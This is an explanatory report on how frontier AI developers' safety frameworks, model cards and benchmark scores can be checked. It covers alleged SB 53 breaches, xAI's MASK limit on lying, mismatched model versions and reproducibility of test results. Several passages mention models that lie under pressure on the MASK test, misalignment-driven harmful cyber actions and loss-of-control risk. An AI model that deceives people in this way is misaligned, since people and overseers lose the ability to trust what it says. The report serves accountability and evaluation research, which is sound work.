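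In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year, including with the release of GPT-6 Astra. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and Astra included no tier for any of the four categories. The Midas Project considered the omission for loss of control especially serious because the Preparedness Framework has no rating for that risk.

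OpenAI replied that it was confident in its compliance. It said it invests heavily in evaluating new risks and developing safeguards, and shares its findings in system cards and safety frameworks. It also said the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, while the newer framework explains how its practices fit specific legal requirements. The company had taken the same position when it announced the new framework (OpenAI, 2026).

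OpenAI's framework promises less than *Fortune* reported. According to *Fortune*, OpenAI had promised to assign every new model a tier in all four categories, with set safeguards for each tier. In the framework, OpenAI commits to using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and the section on safeguards doesn't tie particular measures to particular tiers. The framework has no tiers for harmful manipulation.

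| Risk | Tiers in the new framework | Equivalent in the Preparedness Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offense | Three | Tier 2 matches High, and tier 3 matches Critical |
| CBRN | Three | Tiers 2 and 3 match High and Critical for biological and chemical risks |
| Harmful manipulation | None | None |
| Loss of control | Three, mostly described as exploratory | None, though AI self-improvement overlaps with it |

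The missing tier hardly matters for cyber offense. OpenAI copied the definition of tier 3 almost word for word from its definition of Critical, and Astra's card rates the model as Critical, so the reused text lets a reader work out that Astra belongs in tier 3.

Loss of control is different because no existing rating can stand in for the missing tier. OpenAI never expressly promised to publish the tiers, only to give details of its assessments at each launch, in the system card or elsewhere. It is therefore impossible to tell whether the lack of a tier number breaches the framework, but the lack of any assessment would be more serious.

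OpenAI states in its framework that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control. SB 53 requires developers to publish a summary of the catastrophic risk assessments they make under their frameworks, including the results. If OpenAI assessed this risk for Astra, it should have published a summary, with or without a tier. If it didn't assess the risk, it may not have followed its framework.

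*Fortune* also reported that no section of the cards corresponds to any of the four risks. That claim is too strong, because the safety overview in the card OpenAI published for Astra begins with cybersecurity. The same passage describes stronger protection against harmful cyber actions that result from misalignment, which is relevant to loss of control, but it doesn't estimate how likely or severe the harm would be. Settling the matter would require searching the whole card and any other report that OpenAI published with the model.

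### California's investigation and lawsuit

California has since acted against OpenAI, though apparently over other matters. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August 2026 and served the company with a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

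California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in mid-November. In the California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), he alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that he accuses OpenAI of making deceptive safety claims.

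The state's summary of the lawsuit doesn't mention the missing tiers or GPT-5.3-Codex, so the lawsuit is not an official finding on either of the Midas Project's complaints. The lawsuit's own claims are still allegations.

OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but has since asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, August 2026).

### xAI's limit on lying

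xAI set a much more precise rule. MASK is a test of whether a model will lie when it is under pressure to do so. In August 2025 xAI published a framework that barred the company from deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK. This account of the rule comes from Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article that presents the Midas Project's own findings.

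A week after publishing the framework, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model with a MASK score of 71.9%. As Gallagher describes the rule, it required xAI to hold back a model with that score, so the mark is "not met".

xAI's defense was that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. There is something to this, because MASK tests what a model tells people, and a coding model spends most of its time writing programs. Gallagher replies that the risk of losing control is arguably greater with models that act on a computer. But if xAI wanted an exception for coding models, the place for it was the framework, which the company had finished only a week earlier. An exception that first appears when a model fails the test looks like a change to the rule.

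xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking. Gallagher gives it "an honesty rate of 49%, just below the threshold", which can't be right as written, because the limit is on lying. If 49% is the share of lies, the model passed by one point. If 49% is the share of honest answers and all the others were lies, it lied 51% of the time and failed. The words "just below the threshold" suggest that 49% is the rate of lying and that Gallagher mislabeled it.

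One wrong word could therefore reverse the verdict, so a checker should take both the number and its label from the developer's card. A result this close to the limit also needs a margin of error. On a test with 1,000 questions, the margin would be about three percentage points, so a measured rate of 49% would be compatible with a true rate above 50%. xAI's rule, as Gallagher describes it, doesn't account for this uncertainty.

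Grok Code Fast 1 came out before SB 53 took effect, so its release broke at most a voluntary promise. It is still the clearest apparent breach among these cases, mainly because xAI's promise included a specific number.

### Anthropic's two documents

Like OpenAI, Anthropic has both a voluntary framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and a separate legal one, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published to satisfy SB 53 shortly before the law took effect. Gallagher describes the legal document as much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them.

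In February 2026 Anthropic also weakened the voluntary policy. Version 3.0 dropped the central promise to pause development if the company couldn't meet its safety thresholds. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *TIME* that the company couldn't make such commitments alone while its competitors were "blazing ahead". Another reason, according to Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, was that the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because the alternative was a very costly slowdown. He didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments under this pressure.

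Karnofsky's point also applies to the checklist. When a required action is burdensome, a company has a strong motive to decide that the condition for it doesn't apply. Outsiders usually have the least evidence about whether a condition applies, because that depends on internal tests and expert judgment. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, for example, OpenAI argued that its model lacked the autonomy that would have triggered the safeguards.

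Kaplan and Karnofsky explain why Anthropic weakened its voluntary policy, but not why it wrote a separate legal one. OpenAI says it has two frameworks because the voluntary one can go beyond the law and use different definitions. The same reason could apply to Anthropic. Gallagher argues that Anthropic wrote the legal one to minimize its binding commitments, and notes that the document is so easy to comply with that an auditor would probably find the company had done so.

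Both explanations could be true. SB 53 penalizes a company for breaking its own framework but sets few requirements for how strict the framework must be. A cautious lawyer would advise any company to promise less in the legal document, even if it intended to do much more.

A checker should compare Anthropic's system cards with both its compliance framework and its Responsible Scaling Policy, and record the results separately. A breach of the framework could lead to a penalty under SB 53, while a breach of the policy alone would mainly damage the company's reputation. A false statement about either could still be unlawful if it misled people about how Anthropic manages catastrophic risk.

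Comparing a new card with the current framework also won't reveal that the framework has become weaker. If Anthropic dropped a promise in February, a September card wouldn't violate the current framework by failing to meet it. To find such changes, the checker has to compare successive versions of the framework line by line.

### Promises too vague to check

The most detailed study of what these frameworks commit companies to do comes from the research group SaferAI. Stelling and colleagues graded twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each framework, they recorded a score, quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement on every criterion.

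Anthropic had the highest score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it matched the best of the twelve on every criterion.

| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analyzing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
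| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, since aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their methods. The peer ceiling is a fairer comparison. A company could triple the median score by adopting practices that at least one competitor has already put in writing.

The study grades what companies wrote, so a high score isn't evidence that a company keeps its promises. The researchers acknowledge that the scoring involves judgment and that they assessed whether a commitment was present, not its quality. Anthropic's score is also out of date because the company has since replaced the policy version the researchers graded.

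The main finding for anyone using a checklist is that vague commitments make it hard to tell whether a company has kept them. Most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions, including whether to pause development. All twelve companies scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept, and their thresholds often depend on words with no measurable meaning, such as "severe" or "acceptable". Several measure their risk against their competitors', so standards could fall across the industry without any company breaking its own rules.

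Some of this vagueness is reasonable. A company can't specify the right safeguard for an ability that no model has yet, and a precise rule can turn out to be a bad one. MASK, for example, may have been the wrong test for a coding model. A company could also use vague wording to avoid scrutiny, but we can't tell the reason from the wording alone.

Some commitments had also weakened over time without a clear justification. Stelling and colleagues point out that without a list of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell sensible revision from retreat. SB 53 now requires companies to publish a justification for material changes, but only to the framework they use to comply with the law.

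Counting apparent breaches would be a poor way to rank companies. xAI's apparent breach was easy to see because its promise included a numerical limit. A company that promised only to take "appropriate" care about honesty could have released the same model without visibly breaking that promise. A fairer comparison would also report how many of each company's promises were specific enough to check.

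OpenAI writes in its newer framework that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts", a statement it can't violate because it doesn't require anything. OpenAI could instead promise to name in every system card the outside groups that tested the model, or to state that none did. This small change would let any reader check whether the company kept its promise, and would leave OpenAI just as free to choose its experts.

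## Do reported test scores agree with independent measurements?

A wrong test score can lead to the wrong safeguards even if a company follows its safety framework exactly. The most direct way to check a score is for someone else to run the test. A developer's test of its own model is called a first-party evaluation, and a test by anyone else is called a third-party evaluation.

When a reported score disagrees with an independent measurement, the cause may be a mistake, chance, or a difference in the test setup (the prompts, tools, number of attempts, scoring code and model settings).

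### How often can anyone compare two scores?

Reuel and colleagues built Evaluation Cards partly to make such comparisons possible. On June 4, 2026, Evaluation Cards held about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 tests. The results come from a shared database of scores from leaderboards, testing software and volunteers. The group adds descriptions of the tests and models from other sources.

These sources use different names for the same model, such as "gpt-4" and "OpenAI GPT-4", so a program has to match the names first. It looks for the exact name in a list of known names, then tries again without capital letters and punctuation, and then removes a few standard endings, such as those for quantized copies. Removing these endings treats a quantized model as the original, although their scores can differ. If nothing matches, the program keeps the name and marks it for a person to review.

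The group checked random samples of 200 names of each kind by hand. The program was right for 98.3% of models, 86.7% of metrics and 77.4% of tests. None of these percentages passes the GRIM test for 200 names, so the group probably left some names out of the calculation. The low figure for tests matters more because, as Reuel and colleagues acknowledge, confusing two tests can create false disagreements, and splitting one test into two can hide that a second score exists.

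The program then takes the scores for one model on one test and metric, and flags them if they differ by more than 5% of the metric's range:

(highest score − lowest score) ÷ (highest possible score − lowest possible score) > 0.05

For a score between 0% and 100%, this means a gap of more than five percentage points.

Of 49,865 combinations of a model and a test, 98.2% had results from only one party, often a third party rather than the developer. On MMLU-Pro, a widely used test of knowledge and reasoning, 383 of 401 models had only third-party scores, 6 had only the developer's, and 12 had both. The developer's score can be checked against a third party's only for those 12.

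Where several organizations reported the same metric, 94 of 181 groups of scores (51.9%) exceeded the threshold. Reuel and colleagues also give a much lower figure, 7.2%, for all combinations of a model and a test where more than one party reported scores. There are about 900 of these combinations, so most probably had no two scores on the same metric and couldn't trigger a warning.

Outsiders also disagree with each other, so the 51.9% is not the share of developers' scores that outsiders failed to reproduce. GPT-5's scores on MATH-500, a set of math problems, ranged from 84.7% on LLM Stats to 98.9% on Artificial Analysis, and neither site belongs to OpenAI. For Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro, Hugging Face reported 20.9% and Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, so the two may have tested different models.

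The cause of a gap between scores is hard to find because the test settings are usually missing. Reuel and colleagues looked for two basic settings: the maximum length of an answer and the "temperature", which controls how random the answers are. For the 180 combinations with both first-party and third-party results, developers' entries included 0.0% of these settings and outsiders' entries only 16.6%. Some developers may have published their settings somewhere the database doesn't cover, so the 0.0% may be too low.

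Scores that came only from the developer were most common for agentic tests (15.1%), in which a model carries out tasks with tools, and rare for safety tests (0.8%). The low figure for safety tests is less reassuring than it seems, because the database probably lacks most of the private safety tests in system cards.

### Who reruns the competitors' models?

Developers often compare a new model with their competitors' models. If they run the competitors' models themselves, they produce third-party evaluations of those models. Copying the competitors' reported scores adds no independent evidence, and a difference in scores may then come from the test setups rather than the models.

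In *The novelty exposed*, Türkoğlu (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models, randomly sampled from 64 linked in the documentation of a popular Hugging Face software library. For eight of the reports, the developers reran the comparison models under one setup, and for 22 they copied some or all of the comparison scores. For at least ten, they did neither. Eight reports included a third-party test of the new model. Mistral 7B's developers reran every comparison model and also included an independent human evaluation in their report.

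Developers sometimes have to copy scores because they can't run a competitor's model. Türkoğlu recommends that developers state which scores they copied. This is easy to do, and readers would then know which comparisons to treat with caution.

Two language models coded every report for this study, and a third settled their disagreements. The first two agreed fairly well on the questions about reruns, copying and outside tests (Cohen's kappa of at least 0.73). A program confirmed that each supporting quotation appeared in the report, but no person has checked whether the models interpreted the quotations correctly. The sample also leaves out 80 of the library's 171 model designs because their documentation linked to no paper. Developers who publish no paper probably publish fewer outside tests as well, so the true share of designs with outside tests may be lower.

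### Is the gap larger than chance?

Suppose a developer reports that its model scored 72% on a test of 500 questions, and an outsider gets 66%. That is 360 right answers against 330. The standard error of the difference measures how much the gap would typically vary by chance:

standard error = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

= √(0.72 × 0.28/500 + 0.66 × 0.34/500) ≈ 0.029

The standard error of the difference is 2.9 percentage points, so the six-point gap is about 2.1 standard errors. If there were no real difference, a gap at least this large would appear about 4% of the time. This is modest evidence of a real difference. It is weaker if the checker found the gap by looking through many scores, because about four in every 100 pairs with no real difference would have a gap this large.

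The formula assumes that each side drew its own random set of questions. If both used the same 500, neither can have been lucky enough to get an easier set, so a checker should use a paired test. A paired test looks only at the questions that one run got right and the other got wrong:

gap in standard errors = (only developer right − only outsider right) ÷ √(only developer right + only outsider right)

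The table gives two ways in which the same scores could arise.

| Result on each question | Runs mostly agree | Runs are unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 320 | 238 |
| Only the developer's run right | 40 | 122 |
| Only the outsider's run right | 10 | 92 |
| Both wrong | 130 | 48 |
| Gap in standard errors | 4.2 | 2.1 |

Two runs of one model usually agree on most questions, so the middle column is more realistic. The scores in that column are still 72% and 66%, but the gap between them is very unlikely to be due to chance. To show this, the checker needs the result for every question, and a system card normally gives only the totals.

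The example also shows a problem with Evaluation Cards' five-point threshold, which Reuel and colleagues acknowledge ignores sampling error. A six-point gap on a 100-question test would trigger a warning even though it is less than one standard error, while a four-point gap on a 10,000-question test would not, even though it is about six standard errors.

Ruling out chance doesn't explain the gap. Both scores may be correct but come from different test setups. For example, the outside evaluator might have cut off long answers, or the developer might have used a prompt that suited its model better.

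### The same models under a different setup

In *dQwen3.5*, Xue, Rout and colleagues (2026) built diffusion language models, which can fill in the words of a text in any order instead of writing from left to right. To check their testing software, they rescored four earlier diffusion models and compared the results with 18 scores that the models' developers had published. They also list the differences in setup.

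The median gap was about two points, and 16 of the 18 gaps were five points or less. The table shows a selection of them. MMLU tests general knowledge, and the other tests cover programming.

| Model and test | Published score | Rescored | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B on MMLU | 65.9% | 65.88% | 0.0 |
| Dream-7B on MMLU | 69.5% | 71.45% | +2.0 |
| CoDA on MBPP+ | 46.0% | 41.01% | −5.0 |
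| Dream-7B on HumanEval | 57.9% | 44.51% | −13.4 |
| Dream-Coder-7B on MBPP | 75.9% | 62.40% | −13.5 |

Both large gaps have plausible explanations. On HumanEval, Dream-7B's developers sampled the model's output with some randomness and used a separate program to clean up its code before scoring it. For Dream-Coder-7B, the two evaluations used different problem sets called MBPP, one with 378 problems and the other with 500. The developers also included no worked examples in the prompt, while Xue and colleagues included three.

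A small gap can be stronger evidence of a real difference than a large one if it is measured on more questions. Dream-7B's 13.4-point gap on HumanEval, which has only 164 problems, is about 2.4 standard errors by the unpaired formula. The two-point gap on MMLU is about 3.6 standard errors, assuming that both sides used all 14,042 questions, although the HumanEval gap still matters more to someone choosing a model.

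Small choices in the setup can also change scores. Xue and colleagues changed only the markers around the code in their MBPP prompts. The effect ranged from a fall of 1.4 points to a rise of 6.2, and the smallest models' scores tended to change most.

The rescored result was lower than the published one in 12 of the 18 cases and higher in five. Developers probably choose settings that suit their own models, whereas Xue and colleagues used the same setup for every model. They weren't neutral either, since they were comparing these models with their own.

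Only 2 of these 18 gaps exceed five points, compared with 94 of the 181 groups in Evaluation Cards. Eighteen scores are too few for a firm conclusion, but the contrast suggests that many of the disagreements in Evaluation Cards come from combining scores for different models, tests or setups, and that scores agree more often when someone deliberately repeats a test.

### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

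The best-known disagreement between a developer and an outside tester concerns o3, a model OpenAI announced in December 2024. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said the company could get "over 25%" on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, using "aggressive test-time compute settings", which let the model use a great deal of computing power on each answer. Chen put every other available model below 2%, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*.

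OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025. Epoch AI, the research institute that created FrontierMath, tested o3 on that benchmark and got a score of about 10%. *OpenAI’s o3* (Crouse, 2025) dates Epoch's results to April 18. If OpenAI and Epoch each used about 300 questions, the gap between their scores is roughly five standard errors, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

Both figures can be right. Dataconomy reported that OpenAI's published results included a lower figure that matched Epoch's 10%. The released model was also a different version from the one OpenAI had tested in December. It was tuned for chat and products and used less computing power. Chen had mentioned the special settings, so the gap isn't good evidence of deception. But anyone who remembered only the 25% would have greatly overestimated the released model.

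Epoch AI wasn't a fully independent tester. Its *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* disclosed that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 of the questions. OpenAI could also see the questions and solutions, except for a holdout set of 50. Access to the answers could in principle raise a developer's score, though the extra computing power is enough to explain the higher score here.

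A tester could look for such an effect by comparing a model's score on the 50 hidden questions with its score on the other 250. For a model that scores around 10%, the standard error of the difference between the two scores is about 4.6 points, so this comparison would reliably detect only a large effect.

### Safety tests

The same problems that affect capability scores also affect safety tests, where a misleading comparison can hide a growing risk. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes such a case. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity research group SecureBio, measures how well models troubleshoot laboratory experiments. In OpenAI's system card for o3, both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%, which suggests that the new model was no better at virology.

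OpenAI asked the models to pick one correct answer to each question. SecureBio recommends a harder format in which the model must pick every correct answer and no wrong ones. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier format may have hidden o3's improvement over o1 because both models were close to the highest score they could reach on it. SecureBio published its recommendation after OpenAI's card came out, so OpenAI could not have ignored it.

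SecureBio tested two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The newer one scored 52.0% ± 0.3% on the virology test, higher than every expert who had taken it. That margin looks too small for a 322-question test, where the usual 95% margin would be about 5.5 points. It probably covers only the variation between repeated runs (at least ten) on the same questions. Such a margin can be used to check whether someone else can reproduce the score on those questions, but not to estimate how the model would do on new ones.

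Refusals make safety scores especially hard to compare. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 questions and answers 36 of the other 60 correctly. It scores 36% if refusals count as wrong, and 60% if the tester leaves them out. The second method estimates the model's knowledge better, but it can overstate that knowledge if the model refuses the harder questions. On SecureBio's test about dangerous human pathogens, Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions and GPT-5.4 refused 35%. Both beat GPT-5.5 on the questions they answered.

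Even refusals are hard to count. In some tasks GPT-5.5 said it couldn't help and then gave a partly correct answer. OpenAI had also switched off the filters on biological content for SecureBio's tests, but they were on in the earlier tests of GPT-5.4. SecureBio therefore drew no conclusion about how well GPT-5.5 would refuse harmful requests once released. A developer that measured refusals with the filters on could report a much higher rate without contradicting SecureBio.

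Developers' own safety tests may also use questions that no outsider has. In an August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported results on its "Production Benchmarks", a set of conversations based on real use and built around cases that its existing models handled badly. OpenAI warns that the error rates don't represent average use. An outsider who sampled ordinary conversations would probably find fewer errors, and both results could be correct.

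Choosing questions this way can also make a new model look better than it is. If OpenAI picked some conversations because an older model happened to answer them badly once, a new model would tend to do better on them even if it were no safer overall.

### What does a comparison require?

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. After consulting 23 experts from government, companies and elsewhere, they chose 28 criteria in six groups: the threat a test is about, how testers built and graded it, how they ran the model, the model's results, a baseline such as human performance, and how testers interpreted the results. A report gets one point for each criterion it satisfies, half a point for each it partly satisfies, and zero otherwise.

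Several of the criteria cover the details that a second tester would need.

| Detail that STREAM asks for | Example of a difference it could explain |
|---|---|
| Exact model version | OpenAI announced one version of o3 and released another |
| Number and choice of questions | "MBPP" can mean 378 problems or 500 |
| Answer format and scoring | o3 scored 59% in one format of the virology test and 44% in another |
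| Active safeguards | SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 with the filters off |
| Prompts and other ways of getting the best from a model | New markers around the code changed scores by up to 6.2 points |
| Number of runs and uncertainty | A margin of 0.3 points may cover only repeated runs |

Under STREAM, a developer gets credit only for details in the report itself, not for those found only in the original paper on the test. Like the surveys of model cards, STREAM assesses only the reporting, so a full description of a poor test could get full marks, though readers would at least be able to see that the test was poor.

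Reed and colleagues, who had all helped to write STREAM, applied it to the reports for o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports partly because they were among the most detailed of spring 2025. Two of the three researchers usually graded each test separately, and all three then discussed the results and sent them to the companies for comment. They used 23 criteria rather than STREAM's 28, apparently because some of the 28 are alternatives to each other, such as those for human and automatic grading.

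The Claude report at least partly met 11 of 23 criteria for its best-documented test, while the Gemini report met no more than 5 of the 19 applicable criteria for any test. The o3 report met 11 of 20 for one test but only 8 of 22 for another. Together, the reports at least partly met 16 of the criteria, so each company could have improved its report considerably by adopting what the others did well. For the virology test, for example, Google gave uncertainty ranges but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no uncertainty ranges.

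None of the three reports met the other seven criteria. No company included a sample question, a full description of how it had prompted and run the model, or the results that would have changed its conclusion. The lack of a full setup description is the most serious gap for anyone who wants to repeat a test. All three companies have since released newer models, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed, so these scores shouldn't be applied to current cards.

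Developers have some good reasons for leaving details out. Publishing a question about biological weapons could help an attacker, and publishing a whole test could cause contamination. McCaslin and colleagues suggest removing the dangerous parts of a sample question, or giving the details to an independent group that confirms in the report that it has seen them.

The same arrangement could help with per-question results, which a paired test requires but STREAM's checklist doesn't include. A developer could give an outside tester a list of question numbers, each marked right or wrong, without publishing the questions. The tester could then see where the two runs differed and look for the cause.

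## Is the documented model the one that was released?

A developer may test one system and release another. Its report can then be entirely true of the tested system, and an outsider can reproduce the score exactly, but still learn little about the product. The table gives five ways the released system can end up being different from the tested one.

| What differs | Example |
|---|---|
| Snapshot | OpenAI announced a score for o3 in December 2024 and released a different version in April 2025 |
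| Tuning for a test | Meta entered a special chat version of Llama 4 Maverick on a leaderboard |
| Safeguards | SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 with its biological filters off |
| Silent update | A developer replaces a model's weights and leaves the card alone |
| Base model | Google pointed to tests of Gemini 3 Pro for a product that ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro |

It is normal for the released model to differ somewhat from the tested one, because engineers keep working on the model while tests run. The difference becomes a fault when it could alter the test results and the documentation doesn't mention it.

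### Gemini 3 Deep Think

Deep Think is a mode in which Google's Gemini models reason for longer about hard problems. Google released a major update to it on February 12, 2026. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of solving unfamiliar logic patterns, while Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google promises in its safety framework to run new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", but it published no safety results with this update.

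The Midas Project asked Google about this. According to Gallagher, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations of that model applied. Google later added that it had run further safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Google's corrected position was that the framework didn't strictly require new tests, but that the company had run some and would share them soon.

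A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its announcement, *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, called the model the "upgraded core intelligence" behind the new Deep Think, so the spokesperson's first answer was apparently wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1% on ARC-AGI-2, so most of the jump from 31.1% to 84.6% seems to have come from the new base model, which the older tests didn't cover.

The explanation may be innocent. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) describes the new model as "based on Gemini 3 Pro", which a spokesperson could easily have restated as Deep Think running on Gemini 3 Pro. Given that description, Gallagher probably goes too far in suggesting that Deep Think was running on "an entirely new model".

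The card also supports Google's claim about further tests. It reports that in a full evaluation under the safety framework, mostly in Deep Think mode, the model reached none of the framework's critical capability levels. In cybersecurity, the model passed an earlier "alert threshold", as Gemini 3 Pro had, but Deep Think did considerably worse than the ordinary mode once testers allowed for its extra cost. Google had therefore tested the system it released, but for a week the only public results were for a different one. The card dates the results only to February 2026, so readers can't tell whether Google finished the tests before it released the update.

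Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, thought the critics were focusing on the wrong problem. Anyone can get better results from a model by using more computing power on each answer, so he argued that developers should test what a model can do with a lot of computing power from the start. Releasing a mode like Deep Think would then make little difference to safety. Mowshowitz replied that a mode much better than what outsiders could already build would still need its own tests. Brown's general argument is good, but it doesn't justify using the old results here, because the base model had changed too.

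Google DeepMind had already published a separate card for the previous version of Deep Think, the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), so documenting the mode separately would not have been new.

The Gemini 3.1 Pro card also has signs of template reuse. One footnote refers to earlier versions of "the 2.5 Flash-Lite model card". Another defines positive numbers as improvements over Gemini 2.5 Pro, although the table compares the model with Gemini 3.0 Pro. For training data, known limitations and several other subjects, the card refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card. This is better than copying the text, because readers can see how old it is, but they still can't tell whether anyone checked that the old limitations apply to the new model.

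### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick on April 5, 2025. Its announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), advertised the model's performance for its cost, "with an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". LMArena, also called Chatbot Arena, is a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into ratings. Meta did not release the experimental version that received this rating.

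According to Interconnects' *Llama 4*, many people commented that the model behaved very differently on LMArena than elsewhere. LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that, in these comparisons, the LMArena version gave longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons.

LMArena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The site changed its policies and added the downloadable version, which came 32nd, behind older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to a post in TechEDT's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

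Meta replied that it experiments with many versions of its models. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that LMArena didn't specifically forbid customized models and that the entry had "Experimental" in its name. Meta's announcement also used the word. The claim was therefore accurate, and a careful reader could have seen that the score belonged to another version. But the score appeared in a sentence promoting Maverick, without a warning that the released model might do much worse.

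Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that "results were fudged a little bit", according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks. His remark is stronger evidence of deliberate misrepresentation than the mismatch itself, but it was brief, and he was leaving to start his own company.

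Developers can also gain an advantage by choosing which version to enter on a leaderboard. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Meta privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. The site let some companies publish only their best result and didn't guarantee that the version on the leaderboard matched the one available to the public.

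Selecting the best score inflates it even if no variant is better than the others. Suppose all 27 are equally good, and their measured ratings differ only by chance, with a standard error of 10 points. The highest rating will on average be about 20 points above the true value. Singh and colleagues recommend permanently publishing every score, including those of private variants. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard, and they disclose this.

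### Reflection 70B

In an older case, several parts of a release were in doubt at once. In September 2024 Matt Shumer, the chief executive of a small writing-software company, released Reflection 70B and called it the world's best open model. He described it as a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B trained to correct its own reasoning.

Independent testers who downloaded the weights got much lower scores than Shumer had published. He blamed a faulty upload and gave some testers access to a private version, which scored higher. Users who compared the downloadable weights with Meta's concluded that the model came from Llama 3, not Llama 3.1. Others suspected that the private version was passing questions to Anthropic's Claude.

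Sahil Chaudhary, whose company had supplied the training data, denied serving another company's model. In October 2024 he published an investigation that blamed a bug in the testing code for inflated scores on two math tests. Carelessness could explain the bug, the wrong base model and the bad upload. The suspicion that the private version was Claude was more serious, and comparing the downloadable weights couldn't settle it, because the private version might have been a different model.

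### Checking a model that anyone can download

When a developer publishes a model's weights, outsiders can check much of the model card against the files. The easiest place to start is the configuration file, usually called config.json, which records details such as the model's type, number of layers and vocabulary size. Software uses this file, not the card, to load the model, so a serious mistake in the file will often cause an error.

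Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *I see models being a whole other thing*, surveyed 108 Hugging Face users, of whom 52 explained how they spot a misleading model name. Thirty-six read the card, configuration file or other information that came with the model, 24 inspected or ran the model, and 11 looked at outside sources such as research papers. (A summary in the paper gives the last figure as 11% instead of 21%, probably because someone confused the number of people with the percentage.)

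The next check is whether the model's name and labels fit its structure. Jiang and colleagues built a program for this called DARA, which loads the weights, passes dummy data through the model, and records which kinds of layers connect to each other. A classifier trained on other models then predicts the labels from the structure, and DARA raises a warning if a prediction differs from the developer's label.

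They tested DARA on 4,108 models:

| Label | Example | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Model type | ALBERT | 99.0% |
| Architecture | ALBERT with a final layer for answering questions | 72.0% |
| Task | Question answering | 76.3% |

The paper's abstract gives the accuracy for model type as 94%, and its introduction gives 98%. A third figure, 99.0%, matches the detailed results, so the other two may come from earlier drafts or a different measure.

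DARA's accuracy is the share of models for which it agreed with the existing label. Jiang and colleagues didn't test it on labels known to be wrong, so its recall and precision are unknown. Precision could be low even for model type. If 100 of 10,000 models had the wrong type, and DARA flagged all of them along with 1% of the 9,900 correct ones, about half of its 199 warnings would be real. If 100 architecture labels were also wrong, and DARA caught all 100 wrong ones but flagged 28% of the correct ones, as its 72.0% accuracy suggests, only about 3% of its warnings would be real.

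Many of DARA's mistakes involve models with nearly the same structure, such as the speech models UniSpeech and wav2vec2. Names can also differ from the architecture for harmless reasons. Most developers choose a new name when the architecture changes, but Meta named one model "nllb" because it had a new tokenizer (the component that splits text into pieces). Jiang and colleagues sensibly suggest showing uploaders a warning they can dismiss.

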